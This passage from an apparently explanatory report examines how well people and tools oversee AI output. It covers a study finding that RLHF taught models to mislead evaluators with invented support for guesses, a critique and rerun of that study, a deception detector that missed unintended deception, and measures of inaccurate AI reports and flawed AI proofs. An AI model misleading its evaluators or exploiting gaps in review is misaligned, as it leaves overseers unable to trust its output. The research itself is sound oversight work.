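The program gets the second input right by luck. It wrongly counts "Vasya" as a bracketed word and fails to count "and", so the mistakes cancel out. It also never measures "Vasya", but this doesn't affect the result because "Hello" is just as long.

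The third input is the example string from the puzzle's description. A student who typed it in and worked out the right answer by hand would have caught the error, so the four tests probably did not include it. They were presumably more like the first two rows.

The starting model's program for this puzzle failed the first test a student wrote and passed none of the full suite. RLHF therefore made the model's answer somewhat better but much more misleading. In the puzzle about sums, it made the answer worse and more misleading.

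### Effort, true correctness and a failed detector

Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators made more mistakes because they tried less hard with the trained models' outputs. People judging arguments used their full three minutes for both the trained and starting models. Students spent an average of 558 of the 600 available seconds on a program from the trained model and 540 on one from the starting model. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and the tests were more varied.

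The control models, trained on whether their outputs were actually correct, misled people far less often. The question-answering control was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming control only for passing every APPS test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering control's arguments were often unconvincing because its reward didn't depend on them, and many evaluators chose "unsure". On the programming task, the students' confidence became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

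The detector that reads a model's internal activity failed on the RLHF-trained programs. Anthropic researchers had developed it to catch a "sleeper agent", the stand-in that writes flawed code after a trigger. They had the model process two short exchanges in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI, one answered yes and the other no. The difference in its internal activity between the two gives a direction, and the detector measures how far the activity goes in that direction when the model writes a program. It reached an AUC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent.

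Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the detector and tried many settings, but it still failed on their own model. They conclude that a method which catches deliberately trained deception may miss the unintended kind. Another possible reason for the failure is that the sleeper agent had learned two distinct ways of behaving, whereas a small model that cannot solve a puzzle may have nothing inside it that marks its program as wrong.

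### What the model and its grader could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object to the original experiment's training setup, but they do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Carroll had co-written the study in which chatbots learned to lie to simulated users. They posted the critique on LessWrong, an online forum, in December 2025. The ICLR conference, which had published the original paper in 2025, included the critique among its 2026 blog posts.

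Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment by using feedback from AI models. With the published code and the general reward model, they reproduced the original training pattern, where the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" for some models and "B" for others. The starting model that came with the published code already answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

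Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to how the passages were shortened. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so the original researchers had to shorten some passages. But their code kept only the first 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened versions did not. These are a model's judgments, but GPT-4o picked the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full passage.

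The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story, so in a case like the Parks question they could not check whether the doctor ever spoke the quoted words. They could only reward arguments that resembled those people had believed or preferred before. The model usually could not find out which answer was correct, and guessing a letter and inventing support for it was a good way to earn the reward.

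Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions these restrictions. Its table of training data does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive a short piece of it. A reader could not have worked out from the table what either model saw.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut each puzzle's description to 384 tokens, which removed part of it in about 30% of cases (about 35% in Chandna and colleagues' summary). It also stopped the model's programs at 384 tokens, and some of the benchmark's own sample solutions are longer than that. A model may learn to write dense code to fit this limit, and dense code is harder to read. The limit could therefore explain some of the loss of readability that the original researchers measured. It is less likely to explain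 why the wrong programs passed the students' tests, since the reward came from passing two simple tests. Chandna and colleagues wrote in the December post that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect in programming.

### The corrected training run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a model on QuALITY with the general reward model and a more realistic setup. They gave both the model and its grader the full story. Llama 2 could not process that much text, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, which handles 128,000 tokens. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original had answered first and argued afterwards. Finally, they rewrote the grader's instructions.

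In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% before RLHF to about 50% after it. In the corrected run, training towards a reward model built from ordinary human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, and the model stopped favouring one letter.

The researchers had changed several things at once, so they ran another test. They kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories and hid them from the grader again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story made a large difference. But the drop in accuracy did not return, even though the original flaws were back.

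Restoring the flaws did not restore the original pattern, so the missing information cannot have been the whole cause, although Chandna and colleagues' summary says it was. The older model, the instructions or both must have contributed, but the researchers did not test these separately. They argue that either answer would make the original result look fragile, because it would depend on a particular old model or on small details of the instructions.

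Their test also sets a stricter standard than the original claim, because they looked for accuracy to fall as reward rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted only that approval would rise more than correctness, so a model whose arguments earned more and more reward while its accuracy stayed at chance would fit that prediction. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on a sample of 250 questions, which could be sampling noise.

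The biggest gap is that Chandna and colleagues did not ask people to judge any outputs. They argue that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so it is informative to show that the model no longer exploits the reward model. They also tested only one of the three rewards, though they expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it had no access to the story either. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, on an academic budget.

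### The original authors' reply

In the December post, the original authors replied that popular training software commonly truncates inputs. They agreed that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but said many other companies may not.

They argued that hiding the story from the grader simulates realistic supervision, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and that earlier experiments on AI oversight had also used judges who could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues respond that judges in the earlier work had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opposing debater. Without such help, a judge has no way to tell a genuine quotation from an invented one.

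The comparison with busy people is only partly convincing. The study's evaluators had only three minutes, but they could search the passage, and they rejected more than half of the starting model's wrong answers. The reward models were in a much worse position to judge answers, so they probably put more pressure on the model to sound right than hurried readers would have.

The remaining disagreement is about intent. The original authors wrote that they had built flaws into the rewards on purpose but had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. In their view, deception that results from a flawed reward is not necessarily intended. The model's ability to mislead human evaluators, who were different from the reward models, was unplanned. They called the work a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a problem to study it, and accepted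 that intent is a matter of degree.

This is a fair description of the experiment, but it is a smaller claim than the paper made. A model organism shows that something *can* happen. The paper presented its training as standard practice, which would suggest that ordinary developers should expect the same result. Fluri and other researchers have since made a broader version of this complaint in *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), arguing that many studies of "anthropomorphic misalignment" need stronger evidence before they can be a sound basis for critical safety decisions.

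### Which findings survive

The critique that the training was unrealistic does not affect the human judgments. When the trained models and the starting model defended the same wrong option on QuALITY, evaluators who did not know which model they were judging accepted 65% to 70% of the trained models' answers and 41% to 47% of the starting model's. Careful people with the passage in front of them found the trained models' arguments more persuasive. This is the most useful result for a study of human evaluators.

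The experiment still shows that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone asking it to. The model was trained on proxy rewards, not on the evaluators' verdicts, and a grader that could not see the evidence was enough to teach it to mislead them. Developers may make the same mistake by accident, for example by having a rater judge a report without access to the files it describes.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. On the question-answering task, the model could seldom learn the right answer and the grader could never check it. When both had the story, the rewarded model became more accurate. However, one result in the original paper suggests that the model could learn something from what it saw, because the control trained on true correctness became more accurate on QuALITY too. If that control had the same shortened stories, it must have improved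 by learning from the small share of answerable questions or from clues in the wording of the options.

The corrected run reached 72% accuracy, but nobody measured how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong were to evaluators. They could have become more persuasive even as they became rarer. Suppose, pessimistically, that evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70% after it, as in the original experiment, and 80% of correct answers both times. The share of approved answers that were wrong would still have fallen from about 38% to 25%, because the model was right more often.

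The programming result has held up better, though it rests on ten students and a p-value of 0.049. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, and the limits they found in it affected a minority of puzzles. The original researchers disclosed its main flaw, which is that the reward checks only two easy tests. The result is therefore good evidence about training on weak tests but is less informative about reward models that learn from human ratings.

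Both studies used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies now sell. OpenAI's prover-verifier study offers some support from larger models, since its contractors found solutions harder to judge after training. But that study rewarded correctness, so it doesn't show whether a large model trained on human approval would learn to persuade people of wrong answers. To find out, researchers would need to train a model in a setup where both it and the grader can see the evidence, then test its wrong answers on people.

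## What happens when there is more output than people can read?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided how much each person had to judge and how long they had to do it. At work, AI models can produce far more code and text than before, but reviewers still have the same number of hours in a day. Each output can get longer, and each reviewer can get more outputs.

### A simple model of searching for an error

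Suppose a reviewer spends *t* hours looking for one error in *L* lines, and their attention moves around the code at random. The longer the code, the smaller the chance that they come across the error at any given moment. If that chance is proportional to 1/*L*, the chance that they find the error in the time available is

$$P = 1 - e^{-kt/L}$$

where *k* measures how fast this reviewer searches for this kind of error, in lines per hour. A reviewer who finds a given bug in 300 lines 70% of the time, after an hour of looking, has a *k* of about 361. The table gives that reviewer's results for an hour with code of other lengths, if there is one bug in every 100 lines. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement.

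| Lines to review in an hour | Chance of finding a given bug | Bugs present | Bugs found | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 70% | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 600 | 45% | 6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,500 | 21% | 15 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| 3,000 | 11% | 30 | 3.4 | 26.6 |

In one hour, the reviewer finds more bugs in 1,500 lines than in 300 because there are more to find, and might well think the hour was productive. But the number of missed bugs rises from about one to about twelve. To keep the chance of finding each bug at 70%, the reviewer would need five hours.

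In this model, the chance of finding a bug depends only on the time spent per line, so several short changes are as hard to review as one long change of the same total length. Someone with an hour to review five separate 300-line changes has 12 minutes for each and finds a given bug 21% of the time, the same as for a single 1,500-line change. If the five changes are equally risky, the reviewer does better to spread the hour over all of them than to spend it all on one and approve the rest unread, which would catch only 14% of the bugs.

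More time helps only with errors that the reader can recognise, so the model is too optimistic in implying that anyone with enough time finds everything. Braz and colleagues found that some reviewers missed a planted vulnerability even after a warning that there was one, and a programmer who doesn't know what `[[]] * n` does can read it many times without seeing a bug.

### How speed and size affect inspections

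Software engineers measured the effect of reading speed long before AI wrote code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites Russell's 1991 study of formal code inspections. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

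Inspectors found about six errors per hour at every speed, so those who went faster covered more code and left more errors in it. The search model predicts a similar result when reviewers read too fast to find most errors. Reading five times as fast should reduce the errors found per line by almost 80%, and Russell measured a fall of 78%.

An older pair of measurements fits the model less well. Basili and Perricone, also cited in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found errors in 1.2% of lines at 150 lines per hour but in only 0.6% at 200. Under the model, that increase in speed should reduce the errors found by at most a quarter. Hurrying may do additional harm, or inspectors may have gone faster through simpler code that had fewer errors.

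A later data set also shows faster reviewers finding fewer defects, but it compares two kinds of review. In one organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines per hour and found 14% of the defects. Their colleagues then inspected it at a little over 200 lines per hour and found 68%. If speed were the only difference, the search model would predict about 28% for the faster review. People may be worse at seeing mistakes in their own work, which would explain some of the gap.

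The size of a change seems to affect how well people review it, beyond the time it takes to read, and the search model does not predict this. Barnard and Price reported in 1994 that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller. Two later studies cited in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) also found that reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. One likely reason is uneven attention. Earlier research cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change, so an error in the last file is more likely to get through than the same error in the first. Google's guidelines tell its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large.

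None of these studies randomly assigned people to read the same code at different speeds. They all found an effect in the same direction but don't give a reliable value for *k*, and the code they examined was written by people.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

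| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that the company labelled as AI-written | near zero | about 90% |
| Share that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
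| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

The "before" figures in the first two rows are from January to April 2025. Output per developer rose to 2.09 times that level, though AI was not the only cause. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, based on how each developer's output changed after they started using it.

Pull requests at the company grew in both size and number, but their number grew more. The median pull request is still shorter than the 100 lines that Google calls reasonable, although the share with at least 500 lines rose from 10% to 14%. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The average pull request also had about 16% more lines, so each reviewer had roughly 2.4 times as many lines to read. Under the search model,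 a reviewer who used to find a given bug 70% of the time would find it 39% of the time if they had to read 2.4 times as much in the same hours.

AI review tools took on part of the work, and reviewers approved many pull requests without comment rather than reading everything a little less closely. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a good change may need no comment. But the number of changes doubled while comments did not increase, which is hard to explain unless people were reading less carefully or the changes had become much better.

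Waiting times fit the first explanation. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times did recover, because fewer pull requests went through that kind of review.

#### Other organisations

This company wanted to use AI and set no limit on spending for it, so its output probably grew more than most firms' would. The decline in attention appears elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage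 points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

Comments on other pull requests fell until they were as rare as comments on AI-written ones. Reviewers with too much to read may check all of it less carefully, whoever wrote it. Or some of the code counted as human may have been written by AI, because the methods could find traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end.

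Studies that compare AI-written and human-written changes give mixed results. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although they were merged faster. He et al. also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

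Code review could be declining overall even if AI-written changes get more comments than human-written ones. If reviewers have less time for every change, comparing the two kinds in the same month won't show the decline. Raw comment counts can also mislead, because review bots wrote about half of all the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Why steady revert rates are hard to interpret

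If weaker review had let many more bugs through, we might expect developers to revert (undo) more merged changes. But the share of pull requests reverted at the company fell slightly. Review may have held up, perhaps because the AI tools caught bugs that people no longer did, or more bugs may have gone unnoticed.

A change is reverted only if it has a serious fault, somebody notices, and they decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of changes have a serious fault, people notice 80% of these, and they undo half of those they notice. The revert rate is then 2%. If the share of faulty changes rises to 8% and the share that people notice falls to 50%, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of merged changes with an unnoticed fault rises from 1% to 4%. Recent changes have also had less time for their faults to show.

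Later bug fixes are a better sign of faults. He and colleagues checked whether developers who had a pull request merged opened another one to fix a bug in the same repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests, and 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written ones. However, developers also added new features 4.8 points more often after AI-written pull requests, which has nothing to do with faults. After adjusting for this higher overall activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points (p = 0.78). That p-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so a big increase in quick fixes is unlikely.

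This check misses bugs that a colleague fixes or that surface after two months, and without data on individual files, nobody can tell whether a fix concerned the earlier change. The study also found, less reassuringly, that at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer opened about 2.6 times as many bug-fixing pull requests as without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes might repair old faults that nobody had time for, or new ones that AI introduced. The researchers did not have the company's issue tracker, which might have settled this, or a record of incidents. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

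Research from before AI gives some reason to worry. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises a study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, which found that files with defects after release had been reviewed faster and by fewer people. Similar data could separate the two explanations for AI-written code, if researchers traced each later failure to the change that caused it and to the review that change had received. The link would still be a correlation, because teams may give less attention to files they wrongly consider safe.

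A third possibility is that human review never caught many serious bugs, so losing some of it leads to few extra reverts. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, relies partly on a study at Microsoft that found that reviews rarely catch deep errors in a program's logic. Other research, cited in *Does Order Matter?*, found that 75% of the defects that reviewers caught made the code harder to change later but did not stop it from working. If people mostly catch defects like these, less review would make code harder to maintain over several years, and neither reverts nor a week of bug fixes would reveal it. Even then, human review may still be needed, because the remaining quarter of the defects may include the serious ones.

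### Reading the AI's reports instead of the code

People who cannot read all the code may rely on the AI's reports about it. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) measured how accurate such reports were in one project. Over several weeks, Anthropic's Claude wrote a 21,000-line tool for analysing Apple software and a test suite of similar size. A person gave 678 instructions but wrote none of the code. Reading the tool and tests once at 200 lines an hour would have taken more than 200 hours, or over five working weeks. Over a quarter of the person's requests were questions about how the project worked.

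Leith split Claude's replies into separate statements and had two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, check about 3,900 of the most prominent ones against the code and the project's records. A person then checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% of them in every category. The figures here are from Anthropic's model, and OpenAI's model gave very similar ones.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
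|---|---|
| A single fact, such as the number of tests that passed | 94.3% |
| How an existing part of the code works | 91.1% |
| Why something went wrong | 89.3% |
| A proposed change and what came of it | 79.4% |

The last figure understates the proposals' accuracy because it counts every proposal the user rejected as inaccurate. Excluding those proposals, it is 93.4%.

Even at these accuracy rates, many replies contain an error, because a reply usually contains several statements. If each of four statements is 94% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 22%. In the project, 22% to 23% of replies contained at least one inaccurate statement, not counting proposals. The true share could be higher, because Leith did not score every statement.

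Some of the errors would have been very hard to notice from the text. Claude wrote that four functions ran "millions of times" during any analysis, but the highest count it had measured, 33 seconds earlier, was 296,681. On another occasion it proposed raising a limit in the code, expecting this to recover some missing data. The user asked in one sentence for a test first, and the change recovered nothing at any of the settings Claude tried. Careful reading of the proposal would probably not have revealed this.

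Leith also counted coding mistakes that Claude corrected before saving its work. Claude wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them the tests caught an error. Eight of these errors were in the tests, four were in the tool's code, and three were tests that Claude had failed to update. Claude had also written the tests, and we can't tell from this count how many errors they missed. All of these numbers come from one project with one user, and a less careful user might have let more errors through.

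### Over 700 mathematical manuscripts in one day

Mathematicians met the same problem in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 problems or groups of related problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time for each result. If an expert needed two working days to read each manuscript, which is a guess, one person would need about six years to read them all.

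OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing 722, because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs and clarifying claims. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. It also reports that some of the corrected manuscripts had flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

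The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised in those first days are 2.4% of the total. Like the revert rate, this is not an error rate, because it reflects only the errors that somebody found in the manuscripts that somebody checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Others could not get far enough into the manuscripts to judge them. A mathematician at Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

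AI-written proofs had been much worse earlier in the year. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes a mathematician named Litt, who said that models solved "maybe eight" problems and produced thousands of pages of "garbage" in the first round of First Proof, a project that tests AI models on research problems. According to the article, models sometimes bury a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation, and a tired reader of a long proof is least likely to look there.

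#### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A conventional proof is only as reliable as the people who have read it, and a single wrong sign on page 40 can invalidate it. If a Lean proof passes the computer's check, readers can skip the steps and check only that the definitions and final statement, which might fill a page or two, match the manuscript's claims. In the search model, *L* is then much smaller and no longer grows with the length of the proof. Sutherland's concern is about the remaining results, more than half, for which a person still has to read everything.

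The remaining part can also go wrong, because a flawless proof may not prove what the paper claims if the formal statement includes an extra assumption. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anyone who read only the paper would have been relying on an argument that no computer had checked. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

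A reader also has to decide whether the proven statement is the one that matters. Later in October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and five physicists examined it before its release. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, complains that their assessments of the central result mainly checked that the Lean code matched the written claims. Its author, a fierce critic of the project, argues that OpenAI was wrong to call one of the accompanying results a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, because it has no Higgs field. Lean could not have caught that, since it does not check how a result is described.

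## Which kinds of help let people catch more errors?

Reviewers who cannot read everything can turn to another AI model for help. The helper may point out faults, find sources, give a verdict, argue a case or review the work itself. Researchers usually report how much the help raises people's average accuracy, but this can hide whether people catch the helper's mistakes. If a helper is right nine times out of ten, people who copy it will be 90% accurate while accepting all of its mistakes. Measuring people's accuracy separately for cases where the helper is right and cases where it is wrong is more informative.

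### Critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of a language model trained to criticise short summaries that answered a question about a passage. Models or people wrote some of the summaries in the ordinary way, and people wrote others with a subtle flaw planted to mislead the reader. Evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than evaluators working alone, and the critiques helped with both natural and planted flaws.

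The study also found that models may recognise flaws they do not mention in a critique. An evaluator who takes a short list of complaints as a sign that the rest is fine could therefore miss errors the model was able to detect.

A wrong critique points the reader to a problem that isn't there, which wastes time and may lead them to reject a good answer, as some of OpenAI's trainers did after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented. It is less likely than a wrong verdict to make them approve a bad answer. Explanations of why an answer is right are riskier than critiques, and the plain-English comments on assertions gave programmers no overall benefit.

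### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of presenting the same AI help. The Google DeepMind team hired participants through the recruitment website Prolific to judge whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and let them search the web. An AI assistant had already split each sentence into claims, searched for sources, picked out quotations, reasoned about the claims and given a verdict. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

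The assistant judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individuals without help managed 75.1%. But there were 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower, and there it was right only 60.5% of the time. A majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of them. Since people could still add something on these sentences, the researchers tested the different kinds of help there. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, saw nothing or some part of the assistant's work. These are the main results:

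| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict alone | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Significantly lower |
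| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |

Only the selected quotations raised accuracy overall, to 73.3%. The gain was between four and six points, because accuracy for unaided people is reported as 69.3% but the figures in the table imply about 67%.

People who saw all of the assistant's work did best when it was right and worse than unaided people when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that it could mislead them. Raw search results made no difference, perhaps because participants could run a search themselves. The assistant seems to have helped by finding the relevant sentences on the web pages.

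The 64.0% figure shows that quotations did little harm when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion, but not that people can resist misleading quotations. The researchers sorted the sentences by the assistant's final verdict, which people given only quotations never saw, and the quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been sound.

#### What practice changed

The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Practice probably explains most of this rise, although weaker participants may also have dropped out. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the full display with a verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate than no help.

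In the same study, Jain and colleagues let the assistant decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people. This arrangement was right 89.3% of the time with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw quotations. But the people who saw quotations worked later, when the pool had more practice. In the last round, the arrangement reached 90.3% with unaided people, so the quotations may account for only about half of the two-point gain.

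### Two possible answers

Jain also led a follow-up with harder and more varied questions, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources, ranging from graduate-level science questions to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered all of them. On 122 of the items where the model was least confident, the researchers compared people working alone with people who saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

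| Items | People alone | People who saw two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 that the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| 76 that the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But their accuracy on those items did not fall. Wrong suggestions could not lower accuracy much, because unaided people got fewer than one in five of these items right, compared with 61.5% in the fact-checking experiment. The second suggestion was also sometimes correct when the first was wrong.

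Evidence of harm was clearer on individual items. On 15 items, most people working alone answered correctly, but most people who saw two wrong suggestions did not. On 24 others, most people answered incorrectly alone but correctly when they saw a correct suggestion. Suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, for example by telling the reader what to look for in a long passage. On tedious items, such as deeply nested logical expressions, people seemed to use suggestions as a shortcut. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

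#### Splitting the question into parts

Another group received the items broken into smaller questions. GPT-5-mini answered the ones it was confident about, people answered the others, and the model combined the answers into a final one. The results did not differ significantly from those of people working alone, either when the model was right (35.8%, against 43.5% for people alone) or when it was wrong (20.5%, against 19.3%).

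The method appeared to help with some kinds of question and hurt with others, but the samples are tiny. The 25-point gain on QuALITY passages was four questions out of 16, and the 42-point loss on graduate-level science was five out of 12. Its failure on the deception transcripts is more informative, because the model would split a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so people were never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

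The deception transcripts also showed a problem with giving people only the cases where a model is unsure. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong about them as when it was right, so its confidence was not a useful way to pick the cases that needed a person. People could have helped, because they and the model noticed different things. In one set of transcripts, people caught an assistant coaxing a user into handing over a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links disguised as educational material. Across all items in the main comparison, letting people decide some cases raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

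### Verdicts with sources attached

Verdicts can help when the assistant is reliable and its reasons are easy to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using court cases in which a company that buys debts sues someone who does not respond. A court can then rule for the company by default if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases the court had approved and found that 4% should never have received a judgment and another 10% needed a smaller award.

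The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students did half of the reviews with an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gave an explanation and linked to quotations or tables in the original files. The software discarded any quotation it could not find in the files, so the assistant could not support a recommendation with an invented quotation.

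Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations where unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from its correct recommendations outweighed these losses.

A rough estimate from the published catch rates for each requirement is that unaided students missed about 22 of 89 defects (25%) and assisted students missed about 14 (16%). Six of the eight additional catches involved the requirement that the company not ask for more money than it did in its original complaint. On most of the other requirements, the assistant mainly reduced false alarms. For instance, when students reported a problem with the date of the last payment, they were right 41% of the time without help and 57% with it.

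The verdict probably helped here for two reasons. The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so students would have improved even by copying it. Checking a highlighted date was also much quicker than finding it in about 55 pages. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, because no group saw verdicts without quotations. Quotations do not always prevent over-reliance. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict did worse when the verdict was wrong.

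Highlighting can help people even when it doesn't tell them whether the work is correct. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighted passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

The court experiment used students who were new to the task, and it lasted four hours. People who use the assistant every day may come to trust it too much, or they may learn which of its recommendations to doubt. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

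### Models that argue against each other

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. This should help if each model points out the other's errors and true claims are easier to defend than false ones. One of the two models is always wrong, so the judge's accuracy directly measures how well people resist the wrong one.

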